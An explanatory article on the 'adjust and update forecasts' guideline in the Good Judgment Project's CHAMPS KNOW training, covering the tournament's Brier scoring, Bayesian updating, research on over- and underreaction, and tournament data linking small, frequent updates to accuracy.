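# Adjusting and updating forecasts: the "A" guideline in Good Judgment's CHAMPS KNOW training

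## What the guideline says and where it comes from

"Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate" is one of ten guidelines in CHAMPS KNOW, a short forecasting course named after the guidelines' initials. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, wrote the course for volunteers in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The guideline applies after a forecaster has given a first answer. Someone who says in January that there is a 30% chance of a ceasefire by June has to decide, as the months pass, whether 30% is still right.

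### The tournament

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) traces the tournament to a report in which the US National Academy of Sciences called for systematic records of the accuracy of intelligence analysts' probability forecasts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, responded with a competition. Five university-based groups recruited forecasters, collected their probabilities and tried to produce the most accurate forecasts. The Good Judgment Project won.

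The competition ran for four seasons of roughly nine months each, from September 2011 to May 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that each year forecasters saw between 100 and 150 questions that intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security. One was whether Russia would test an intercontinental ballistic missile before a given date. Volunteers chose which questions to answer.

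Questions in the first two seasons stayed open for an average of 102 days, with a range of 2 to 418, according to Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The organisers encouraged forecasters to update their numbers as often as they wished until a question closed. A first forecast left unchanged could therefore stand for three months while circumstances changed, and the scoring system penalised the forecaster for that.

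### How the scoring treated old forecasts

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is a squared error. For a question with two possible outcomes, let *f* be the probability that the forecaster put on the outcome that actually occurred. Then

Brier score = 2(1 − *f*)²

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. A forecast of 50% always earns 0.5, and a forecaster who put 75% on what then happened gets 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. (Many other forecasting sites leave out the factor of 2, so their scores run from 0 to 1.)

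The project calculated this score for every day a question was open and then averaged the daily scores. If a forecaster did nothing on a given day, the project used their last forecast. According to *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), the project gave forecasters the average score of the others in their experimental group for the days before their first forecast and for any questions they skipped. The designers wanted people to take on questions where they expected to beat the average, and to revise whenever they could improve on their last forecast.

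Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event does not happen. A forecaster who says 60% on the first day and never updates has put 40% on the correct outcome and scores 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 every day, so the final score is 0.72 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead cuts the estimate to 20% after day five, each of the last five days scores 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, and the average over all ten is 0.40. Making the same cut after the first day would lower the average to 0.144. Timing matters a good deal here because a correct revision improves the scores only for the days that are left.

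A revision in the wrong direction also worsens the score. If the event happens, the forecaster who stayed at 60% scores 0.32, while the one who cut to 20% after day five scores 0.80.

A little algebra shows what a stale number costs on average. Suppose a forecaster now believes the probability is *p*, while the forecast on record is still *q*. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score for that day is

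2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can avoid. The second is the expected penalty for leaving an old forecast in place, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters do best in expectation by reporting what they believe. Because the penalty grows with the square of the gap, a forecast that is 5 percentage points out of date adds an expected penalty of 0.005 a day, while one that is 40 points out of date adds 0.32. Updating therefore matters much more when a forecast is far out of date, which gives "when appropriate" some meaning even before considering how to weigh evidence.

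Forecasters who answered enough questions received the same gift certificate regardless of accuracy, and those with good scores were rewarded with a place on a leaderboard. Because people chose their own questions, and some questions were much harder than others, the researchers usually compared forecasters using standardized Brier scores, which measure each forecaster's result against everyone else's on the same question.

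### From CHAMP to CHAMPS KNOW

In the first season the A did not stand for adjusting. Chang and colleagues set out both versions of the course:

| Letter | CHAMP (first version) | CHAMPS KNOW (from season 3) |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Comparison classes |
| H | Historical trends | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Averaging | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate |
| M | Mathematical models | Mathematical and statistical models |
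| P | Predictable biases | Post-mortem analysis |
| S | | Select the right questions to answer |
| K | | Know the powerful actors and what they want |
| N | | Norms and procedures that institutions follow |
| O | | Other points of view to take into account |
| W | | Wildcards, such as accidents and rare shocks |

"Averaging" meant combining several estimates of the same thing, from models, polls or expert panels, into one. The training included advice about revising forecasts from the start, but this advice had no letter of its own. Mellers and colleagues report that the first trainees learned to look for historical trends, extrapolate the ones that persisted and allow for the passage of time, all of which would have come under H. The training also warned them against belief persistence, the habit of holding on to an opinion after the evidence for it has gone, which would have come under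 P with the other predictable biases.

A separate group of first-season volunteers took a different course, on thinking through scenarios, known by the acronym QUEST. It included warnings about over-correcting and about predicting too much change. The project therefore covered both ways of getting a revision wrong in 2011, but with different groups of trainees.

For the second season, the project merged the two courses. In the third, it made larger changes, adding the S and the four political letters and modifying the original five. Chang and colleagues write that the team based these changes on lessons learned and on watching the best forecasters. They do not tie the new A to any particular observation, but a likely source is the pattern in the first two seasons' data that accurate forecasters revised their forecasts often. If so, the guideline began as a description of what successful forecasters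 did, which leaves open whether frequent revision makes people accurate or is merely associated with accuracy.

The lesson taught forecasters to review their existing forecasts in light of new events and the passage of time. The passage of time is easier to overlook because there is no news to prompt an update. On a question such as "Will the two sides sign a treaty before 1 June?", each quiet week leaves less time for a signing, so the probability should usually drift down.

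The project did not prescribe how often forecasters should update or by how much. Across all four years, the training covered what Chang and colleagues call basic principles of belief updating, meaning that the size of a revision should reflect how much the new evidence proves. Atanasov and colleagues, several of whom worked on the project, say the course was meant to improve accuracy in general rather than teach a particular pattern of updating, and that it gave no general advice to make small revisions. Their finding that the most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps came later and was not part of the lesson.

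In the fourth season, the S changed to "Select the right level of effort to devote to each question". This also applies to updating, since forecasters with jobs can't recheck dozens of open questions every morning.

### The randomized test of the course

The project randomly assigned volunteers to take the training or not, and those who returned for another season generally stayed in the same group. Chang and colleagues compare the groups' mean Brier scores for each year, where lower scores are better.

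| Season | Untrained forecasters | Their score | Trained forecasters | Their score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, CHAMP | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, QUEST | 152 | 0.42 | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

(These figures follow the article's summary table. Its running text swaps the standardized scores of the two groups for season 4, which would put the untrained forecasters ahead.)

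The difference was statistically significant in every season, though by a smaller margin in the last two. It was modest. Somebody who put 56% on the right answer every day would score about 0.39, while 58% would score about 0.35. That is still a good improvement from a course that took an hour at most at the start of a nine-month season. One weakness is that the researchers counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions in the season. They applied that filter after random assignment, so the groups they compared were not exactly the ones randomly assigned.

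The experiment tested the whole course. No group took CHAMPS KNOW without the A lesson, so nobody can say how much of the gain, if any, came from it. Chang and colleagues said their aim was to find what worked in order to win, and they left separating the effects of the individual principles to future research.

The training clearly worked before any of its letters stood for updating. The biggest improvements came in the first two seasons, when the A still stood for averaging, which is a reason not to give the updating guideline too much of the credit. The smaller improvements in later seasons don't show that the new A did harm, because the volunteers, the questions and much of the rest of the course had changed too.

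The timing of the benefit also suggests that a good part of what trained forecasters had learned was how to choose a better starting point, because they were already ahead in a question's first week, before they had much to revise. In their 2014 paper, Mellers and colleagues split the forecasts on longer questions by when people made them. Among first-season forecasters working alone, those with probability training (the CHAMP course) averaged 0.40 in the first week, against 0.44 for the untrained, and 0.29 against 0.31 in the last. In the second season the gap was 0.04 at the beginning and 0.02 at the end, but the effect of training was statistically significant only in the middle of the time a question was open.

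The same researchers tested whether training worked only by getting people to forecast later or revise more often. They added the date of the first forecast and the number of forecasts per question to their statistical model, and the effect of training remained in both seasons. More frequent revision may therefore explain part of the effect, but it cannot explain all of it.

### How the book restates the advice

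Most people who know the guideline learned it from *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner's popular book. The title refers to the top 2% of the project's forecasters in each season, who were put together in elite teams the following year. The book ends with a list of rules called *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*. Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that these rules are based on the CHAMPS KNOW training but not identical to it.

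The A guideline corresponds to Tetlock and Gardner's fourth commandment, "Strike the right balance between under- and overreacting to evidence." Forecasters underreact when they change a forecast less than the evidence warrants and overreact when they change it more. Tetlock and Gardner compare belief updating to brushing and flossing, which are dull but necessary for good hygiene.

The change of wording matters because a trainee who remembers only "adjust and update" could think the danger is updating too little. The commandment adds the danger of overreacting to every headline. It is also more specific about method. In Kokotajlo's summary, a forecaster should usually make many small updates and occasionally a big one when the situation calls for it, should ask how much likelier the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false, and should keep in mind the base rate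 (how often such things have happened in the past). The preference for small updates was not in the training.

Good Judgment, the forecasting firm that Tetlock co-founded, presents the commandments on its page *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* as behaviours "experimentally demonstrated" to improve accuracy. That claim is too strong for the fourth commandment, which tells forecasters to balance under- and overreaction. The training experiments randomized people to a whole course, and none tested this advice on its own.

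## How large a revision should be

The standard tool for revising a forecast in response to news is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes probabilities. On questions with a deadline, a forecaster can often also calculate how much the passage of time should change the forecast.

### Weighing a piece of news

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. An event with a 25% chance has odds of 1 to 3, or 1/3, because it is a third as likely to happen as not to happen. The rule is then one multiplication:

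new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 25% chance, and the two sides then exchange prisoners. The forecaster estimates that such exchanges occur in 60% of conflicts heading for a ceasefire and 30% of others. The ratio is 2, so the odds double from 1/3 to 2/3, and the forecast should rise to 40%. If the news is instead only a hopeful remark from a spokesman, the forecaster might expect it in 60% of conflicts heading for a ceasefire and 50% of others. The ratio is then 1.2, the new odds are 0.4, and the forecast should rise to about 29%.

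Both pieces of news are equally consistent with a coming ceasefire. They differ in how often they appear when no ceasefire follows, a difference that is easy to overlook.

How many percentage points to move also depends on the starting forecast. A likelihood ratio of 2 moves a forecast from 50% to 67%, but from 5% only to about 10%. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so hopeful remarks from five spokesmen, if independent, have a combined ratio of about 2.5 and justify moving from 25% to 45%. If all five are repeating the same briefing, their remarks count as one piece of evidence, and the forecast should rise only to 29%.

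The arithmetic is easy, but the ratio is hard to estimate. On most political questions it is a guess, and psychologists have found that people sometimes overestimate it and sometimes underestimate it.

### Moving too little and moving too much

In the classic laboratory test, the experimenter secretly picks one of two bags of poker chips, one mostly red and one mostly blue, and draws chips from it. The participant estimates which bag it is. Ward Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, first published in 1968, concluded that people revise in an orderly way but not far enough. They needed roughly two to five observations to move as far as one observation warranted. After the prisoner exchange, a forecaster who underreacted this much would go from 25% to between 28% and 32%, instead of to 40%.

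Atanasov and colleagues name anchoring as another source of underreaction, in which people start from a number they already have and adjust it too little. A forecaster's last forecast is an obvious anchor. Too much confidence in that forecast has a similar effect. In a preregistered experiment, Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) manipulated how much people overestimated the accuracy of their own beliefs and found that greater overestimation reduced updating.

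Forecasters may also overreact. People attend to whatever is recent, memorable and distinctive, and neglect base rates, so they can revise their forecasts much further than they should after a vivid report. Atanasov and colleagues add that US intelligence training stresses the danger of underreacting, which could push analysts to overreact.

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, fit four common errors into one formula. They raise the old odds to one power and the likelihood ratio to another. Bayes' rule is the case where both powers are 1. Here is what each error does to the prisoner exchange, using powers of ½ and 2:

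| Error | What the forecaster does | Forecast after the news |
|---|---|---|
| None | Applies Bayes' rule | 40% |
| Underreaction | Takes the square root of the likelihood ratio | 32% |
| Overreaction | Squares the likelihood ratio | 57% |
| Base-rate neglect | Takes the square root of the old odds | 54% |
| Confirmation bias | Squares the old odds | 18% |

The forecaster with confirmation bias lowers the forecast after good news, because the bias increases the original doubt by more than the evidence reduces it. Overreaction and base-rate neglect produce almost the same forecast here, but they differ when the news is uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1. The overreacting forecaster then correctly stays at 25%, while the one who neglects base rates still moves up to 37%.

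Whether people revise too much or too little depends partly on how strong the evidence is. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that the tendency to revise too little shrank as each observation became less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested much weaker evidence than earlier experiments had used. They showed 500 people a card from one of two equally likely decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely each deck was. People revised too little when the suit was strong evidence, but when it was very weak evidence they revised as if it were twice as strong as it was.

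In the working-paper version by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), participants switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If the fitted curve also held for political forecasts, a forecaster at 25% who met evidence with a ratio of 10 would move to about 64% instead of the correct 77%. A forecaster at 25% who read twenty independent reports with a ratio of 1.05 each, and misjudged every one in the same way, would end at 66% instead of 47%. The errors may not accumulate this fully in practice, because participants who received several signals also gave too little weight to how many there were.

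The researchers explain this by arguing that people usually know whether news should raise or lower their forecast but not by how much, so they make a medium-sized revision, which is too big for a minor headline and too small for a decisive event. When the researchers asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chances during a game, the fans showed the same pattern, overreacting to baskets in the first quarter and underreacting in the fourth. The pattern also appeared in betting on about 260,000 sporting events and in the prices of stock-index options, which moved too much while the outcome was far off.

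This evidence is good, but it doesn't settle how people behave on every kind of question. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, present a model in which people who neglect several features of a problem at once can overreact to both weak and strong evidence, and report experiments that support it. The type of task also matters. Fan, Liang and Peng (2021), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, compared how people infer a hidden fact with how they revise a forecast, given the same information. Participants underreacted when inferring, and Augenblick and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that other tasks can produce overreaction. In the poker-chip studies, people always infer a hidden fact, so the conservatism Edwards found may be a poor guide to how forecasters behave.

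### When nothing happens

On a question about whether an event will happen by a deadline, a day without the event is also evidence. In the simplest case, the event has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it has the same chance of happening each day if it has not already happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 40% chance within 100 days. There is then a 60% chance of getting through all 100 days without one, and with a constant hazard the chance of getting through any 50 of them is the square root of 0.6, or about 77%. So if 50 days have already passed quietly, the chance of a ceasefire in the rest is about 23%. In general, after *t* quiet days the forecast should be

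1 − 0.6^((100 − *t*)/100)

| Quiet days so far | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 25 | 32% |
| 50 | 23% |
| 75 | 12% |
| 90 | 5% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The chance of no ceasefire in the first fifty days is 100% if none is coming by the deadline and 44% if one is, so the likelihood ratio is 0.44. Multiplying the prior odds of 2/3 by 0.44 gives 0.29, which lowers the forecast from 40% to 23%.

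The tournament's scoring rule averages the daily Brier scores. If the ceasefire never comes, the falling forecast scores about 0.12, much better than the 0.32 for a forecaster who stays at 40%. If the ceasefire comes on day 90, the falling forecast scores about 1.18, much worse than the 0.72 for staying at 40%, because the probability had been falling for three months.

The falling forecast is still the better policy, because a forecaster doesn't know in advance which case will occur. If a ceasefire comes, the falling forecast scores worse, averaging about 0.93 over the possible dates, compared with 0.72 for holding at 40%. But weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected score of 0.45 for the falling forecast and 0.48 for the fixed one. This advantage is modest, and luck could easily hide it over a handful of questions.

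In the tournament, the falling forecast would usually have been the better one. Atanasov and colleagues found that timing mattered for 92% of the questions, and that the status quo held in most of these, which made up 73% of all questions.

A constant hazard is only a starting assumption. If a ceasefire can come only through a parliamentary vote on day 80, the first 79 quiet days provide little evidence, and the forecast should stay near 40% until the vote unless there is other news. Sometimes the hazard rises over time, as when negotiators make their concessions just before a deadline. If it rises steadily from zero over the 100 days, the forecast should be about 32% after 50 quiet days and 20% after 75, well above the figures in the table. If the forecaster was initially unsure of the hazard, the forecast should fall faster than in the table, because a long quiet spell is also a sign that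 the daily risk was lower than it seemed.

### Can a good forecast drift in a predictable direction?

A forecaster who expects to lower their forecast to 23% in 50 days if nothing happens might wonder why they shouldn't say 23% now.

Today's forecast should equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If a forecaster says 40% today but expects next week's forecast to average 50%, they already have reason to think 40% is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Update Yourself Incrementally* concludes that a small chance of a large downward revision must balance a large chance of a small upward one.

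Steady drift does not prove bad reasoning, although some people argue that if everybody can see where a forecast is heading, it should be there already. Today's forecast should equal the probability-weighted average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, not the most likely one. With a constant hazard, the ceasefire forecast of 40% has a 99.5% chance of falling by 0.3 percentage points tomorrow and a 0.5% chance of jumping by 60 points to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out, so 40% is right today even though the forecast will almost certainly be lower tomorrow.

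A forecast can also drift rationally when there is no deadline. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, and a good poll is 70% likely if she is going to win and 30% likely if she is going to lose. The next poll has a 54% chance of being good, which would raise the forecast to 78%, and a 46% chance of being bad, which would lower it to 39%. A rise is more likely, but a fall would be larger, and the average forecast after the poll is still 60%. Forecasts for favourites therefore tend to rise gradually, with occasional larger falls.

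The rule does limit what a forecaster can reasonably expect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. A forecaster at 3% who sees a 60% chance of later reaching 6% already expects their later forecast to average at least 3.6%, and should raise the forecast now.

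Carlsmith also says that people should generally expect to move towards the truth as evidence comes in. A reader's comment on his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* gives an exception. Someone travelling down a river that may have a waterfall should become less worried with each mile that passes without one. If the waterfall is at the very end, they will have reasonably moved away from the truth the whole way, like the forecaster whose ceasefire came on day 90.

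Predictable drift is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, because good updaters produce it as well as slow ones. Telling them apart requires looking at many questions. If a forecaster opens a hundred deadline questions at 40%, the event should happen in about forty of them. If it happens in only ten, the forecasts drifted down because they started too high.

### How much movement is reasonable in total

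The same rule gives a benchmark for how much a forecast should move in total. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%.

Let *p* be today's forecast and *p*′ tomorrow's. Subtract the fall in uncertainty from the squared movement, and most of the terms cancel:

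(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

The forecaster knows *p*, and the expected value of *p*′ is *p*, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Expected squared movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, both on each day and summed over all days. No uncertainty is left once the answer is known, so the expected total squared movement equals the uncertainty at the start.

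For a forecast that starts at 40%, the squared changes should add up to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on average. That allows about 6 steps of 20 percentage points or 20 steps of 11 points, counting the last step to 0% or 100%. Halving the size of the steps allows four times as many, so a forecaster can make many small revisions without being erratic.

Thomas Kwa's post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* applies this reasoning to one-point updates. A forecast that starts at 50% and moves only in steps of 1 point needs 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, and one that starts at 20% needs 1,600. Kwa concluded that someone following a question as eventful as AI risk should often change their forecast by a point in a week. The benchmark sets the expected total movement, but the number of steps depends heavily on how evidence arrives, as a reply to the post showed. If a 50%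 risk is spread evenly over ten years and there is no other news, the forecast falls by only about 0.1 points in a typical early week, and the expected number of weeks with a change above one point is 0.5.

The constant-hazard ceasefire example shows why it is hard to judge a forecaster from one question. If the ceasefire never comes, the forecast falls from 40% to zero in tiny steps, and the squares of those steps add up to less than 0.002. If it does come, the jump to 100% makes the total about 0.6 on average. A 40% chance of 0.6 gives the required average of 0.24, but no single run of the question would produce a total close to that. Very little movement on one question is therefore not evidence of underreaction.

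Too much movement on one question can be a sign of irrational updating, but only in extreme cases. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of squared changes in probability. For a forecast that starts at 50%, they prove that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, and their numerical work suggests the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take 33 swings of 20 percentage points.

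The test becomes useful when a forecaster has answered many questions. Augenblick and Rabin divide average movement by the average fall in uncertainty. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement, which is about what they found among tournament forecasters. A high ratio suggests overreaction or base-rate neglect, and a low one suggests underreaction or confirmation bias. As a rule of thumb, they apply the standard statistical test only when total movement is at least 3. For questions that open at 40%, reaching that total takes about 13 resolved questions.

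A ratio near 1 does not guarantee good forecasting. Someone who misses an important piece of news but responds sensibly to the rest can still pass. So can someone who overreacts early in a question and underreacts later, because the two errors cancel out in the total. The test also cannot detect mistakes in a revision that starts from exactly 50%, where 2*p* − 1 is zero. A well-calibrated forecaster can also fail the test. If someone bases each forecast only on the latest piece of evidence and ignores everything before it, their 80% forecasts may come true 80% of the time, but their forecasts will swing far more than the benchmark allows.

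## What the tournament data show about updating

In the tournament's first two seasons, before the A stood for updating, forecasters who revised often were already more accurate than those who did not. Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 people who took part in both seasons and made at least 30 forecasts, choosing from 199 questions. On average, they made only 1.58 forecasts per question, so they never revised many of their first forecasts.

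The number of forecasts per question had a correlation of −0.49 with the standardized Brier score, on which lower is better. Nothing else the researchers measured came close:

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with standardized Brier score |
|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | −0.49 |
| Time spent deliberating before a forecast | −0.30 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Score on a pattern-reasoning test | −0.23 |
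| Political knowledge (second-season test) | −0.20 |
| Probability training | −0.17 |
| Number of questions attempted | 0.07 (not significant) |

Some of this advantage arises because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. Mellers and colleagues partly checked this by also fitting their statistical model to each person's first forecasts alone, and then to the last ones. The link between updating frequency and accuracy disappeared for first forecasts and grew stronger for last forecasts. Frequent revisers were therefore no more accurate at the start, once the model allowed for ability, knowledge, training and teamwork, and gained their advantage while the question was open.

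The researchers treated the number of forecasts per question as a measure of effort, alongside deliberation time. They did not look at how much people changed their forecasts when they revised them.

### Frequency, size and confirmation

Atanasov and colleagues separated update frequency, confirmation rate and update magnitude, which a simple count of forecasts mixes together. In their example, a forecaster estimates the probability that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. She starts at 25%, later confirms that forecast by re-entering 25%, then goes up to 45% and finally down to 9%. Her update frequency is 3, which includes the first forecast but not the confirmation. Her confirmation rate is 25%, because one of her four entries is a confirmation. Her update magnitude is 28 points, the average of her 20-point and 36-point moves.

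The study covered 481 questions from all four seasons and 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They averaged 2.0 forecasts per question, with steps of 20 points, and 19% of their entries were confirmations.

The researchers split each person's questions at random into two halves and measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, so that one surprising event would not affect both. They repeated this 50 times. The habits were very stable. A person's update frequency on one half of the questions correlated at 0.98 with their frequency on the other half. The correlation was 0.79 for update magnitude and 0.75 for accuracy.

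An untrained forecaster with average habits would have had a Brier score of 0.36. The table shows how the predicted score changes when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average and the others stay the same.

| Habit | Low value | Predicted score | High value | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | 1.1 forecasts per question | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Update magnitude | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
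| Confirmation rate | 1% of entries | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

For comparison, training lowered the predicted score from 0.36 to 0.34.

Confirming a forecast was associated with slightly lower accuracy, but only when comparing people who revised equally often. Frequent updaters also tended to confirm more, and the raw correlation between confirming and accuracy was almost zero. The association is odd, because re-entering an unchanged forecast cannot affect the score. A likely explanation is that some forecasters returned to a question and left their forecast unchanged when they should have revised it.

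The researchers also divided people into four groups at the median frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median magnitude (19 points).

| Group | People | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent updates | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent updates | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent updates | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
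| Large, infrequent updates | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities differ from how often the events happen, so lower is better. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that do not, so higher is better. The best group was better calibrated than the worst, but most of its lead, 0.119 out of 0.140, came from discrimination.

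### Why small steps go with accuracy

Small updates were mostly a sign of a good first forecast. In the model of first forecasts, people whose updates were one standard deviation smaller scored 0.12 standard deviations better. For last forecasts, the advantage was 0.04. Updating more often was not linked to the accuracy of first forecasts, but it was linked to an advantage of 0.18 standard deviations on last forecasts.

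A forecaster who starts near the right answer can get there with smaller updates. Suppose an event never happens. One forecaster opens at 20% and gets down to 2% in three revisions, which average 6 points. Another opens at 65% and gets down to 5% in three revisions, which average 20 points. The second forecaster will have larger updates and a worse score because the opening forecast was further off. Smaller updates from 65% would have made the score even worse.

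Frequent updaters could score better partly because their last forecasts usually come later, when the answer is easier to see. Atanasov and colleagues therefore also compared individual forecasts, adjusting for how far into the question period each was made. The more frequent updaters were still more accurate, by roughly 0.1 standard deviations.

Frequent revision is partly a sign of hard work. Frequent updaters attempted more questions, logged in more often and clicked on more of the news links on the site. They also knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking. But their first forecasts were no better than other people's, so the work seems to have improved their accuracy through the revisions.

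Effort explains the size of updates much less well. People who made small updates clicked on no more news links than others, and they logged in less than people who updated equally often. They scored higher on fluid intelligence, which the project measured with tests of reasoning and numeracy.

The evidence for small steps is also weaker on some kinds of question. On the 73% of questions where timing mattered and the status quo held, small steps clearly predicted accuracy. On the remaining questions, the estimated effect was about a third as large and not statistically significant, although only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them to be included in the analysis. Atanasov and colleagues argue that their results would hold even if change were more common, but this comparison gives that claim limited support. They accept that the pattern may not hold for sports or clinical drug trials,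 where a single event can justify a very large revision.

### The superforecasters

The main analysis excluded forecasts that superforecasters made after their promotion, but Atanasov and colleagues examined 175 superforecasters separately. These superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main sample. Their updates were smaller, averaging 11 percentage points instead of 20, though an 11-point change is still substantial.

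Among superforecasters, those who made smaller updates were also more accurate, and the effect was about as strong as in the main sample. The effect of update frequency was a third weaker and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The smaller sample accounts for much of that, but diminishing returns are plausible too. A forecaster who checks a question only twice in three months will probably miss some news that a third check may catch, and there is less left to catch after four revisions.

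The superforecasters had all taken the training and worked in teams of 12 to 15, where colleagues could alert them to news, so it is hard to know how much of their behaviour depended on this help. The project had also selected them for accuracy, so their habits are those of successful forecasters working in unusually good conditions.

### Would changing the habit improve the forecasts?

None of these comparisons randomly assigned people to revise more often or in smaller steps. The training experiment comes closest, because the project assigned the course at random. Atanasov and colleagues found that trained forecasters made 12% smaller updates on average and updated 15% more often, though the difference in frequency was not quite significant (p = 0.075).

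The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect occurs through an intermediate step. Smaller updates accounted for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%. More frequent updates accounted for 17%, with an interval from −2% to 35%, so the true share could be zero.

The 29% is easy to overinterpret because the project randomized the training but not the size of people's updates. Mediation analysis assumes that nothing else affects both update size and accuracy, but a better first forecast leads to both smaller updates and a better score. The course taught people to start from base rates, which should have improved their first forecasts. The article says at one point that smaller increments "in turn boosted accuracy", but it also warns that simply telling people to make small updates may not help them.

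Figures from Chang and colleagues show how the number of forecasts per question changed from season to season.

| Season | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 4.27 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 3.11 |

It probably isn't safe to attribute the jump to 4.27 forecasts per question in season 3 to the lesson on updating, although that was the first season in which the course had a letter for it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the 4.27 doesn't fit the article's other numbers. Trained forecasters made 113 forecasts each that season, and everyone in the sample had attempted more than 30 questions, so their average should have been below 3.8 per question. In season 4 the lesson was still in the course, but the gap was small and not significant.

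Chang and colleagues also tested whether the number of forecasts per question accounted for part of the training's benefit, and found that it did in seasons 1 and 3 but not in seasons 2 and 4. (In their discussion section they count three successful years, which doesn't match their results.) Season 1 came before the new A guideline, so the guideline cannot explain that season's result.

### Too little movement or too much?

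Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated people's forecasts as if every update had been smaller or larger. They left the first forecast unchanged, multiplied each later change by a fixed percentage, and scored the resulting final forecast.

Shrinking forecasters' updates by up to 30% worsened their scores by up to 4%, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. Those who made small updates would have gained about 0.7% from larger ones, slightly more than the average forecaster. The researchers concluded that forecasters tended to underreact slightly.

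This seems to contradict another of their findings. Forecasters moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's benchmark for total squared movement. The average excess was 0.074 for forecasters who updated in large steps and 0.006 for those who updated in small ones. By comparison, the expected total for a forecast that opens at 40% is 0.24.

The two results are compatible because the simulation depends almost entirely on the net change from the first forecast to the last. If *k* is the multiplier, then, unless a forecast hits 0% or 100% along the way,

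new last forecast = first forecast + *k* × (last forecast − first forecast)

In the Assad example, the forecaster starts at 25% and ends at 9%. She would end at 13.8% if her updates were 30% smaller and at 4.2% if they were 30% larger. If Assad stays in office, the larger updates give the best final score. They would also have taken her to 51% in the middle instead of 45%, further from the truth, but the simulation scores only the last forecast.

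A person can therefore move too much along the way and still not end up far enough from the starting point. Suppose someone goes from 40% to 60%, 30%, 50% and then 20%, and the event does not happen. Including the last step from 20% to 0%, the squared changes add up to 0.30, which is more than the expected 0.24. But the last forecast was still too high, and enlarging all the updates would have improved it. A pattern like this across many questions would produce both of the researchers' results.

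Overconfident opening forecasts may also explain the excess movement more simply. Someone who starts at 5% on events that happen 20% of the time will be surprised too often, and the large corrections that follow will count as excess movement even if each one is sensible. The benchmark cannot distinguish this initial overconfidence from overreaction to news.

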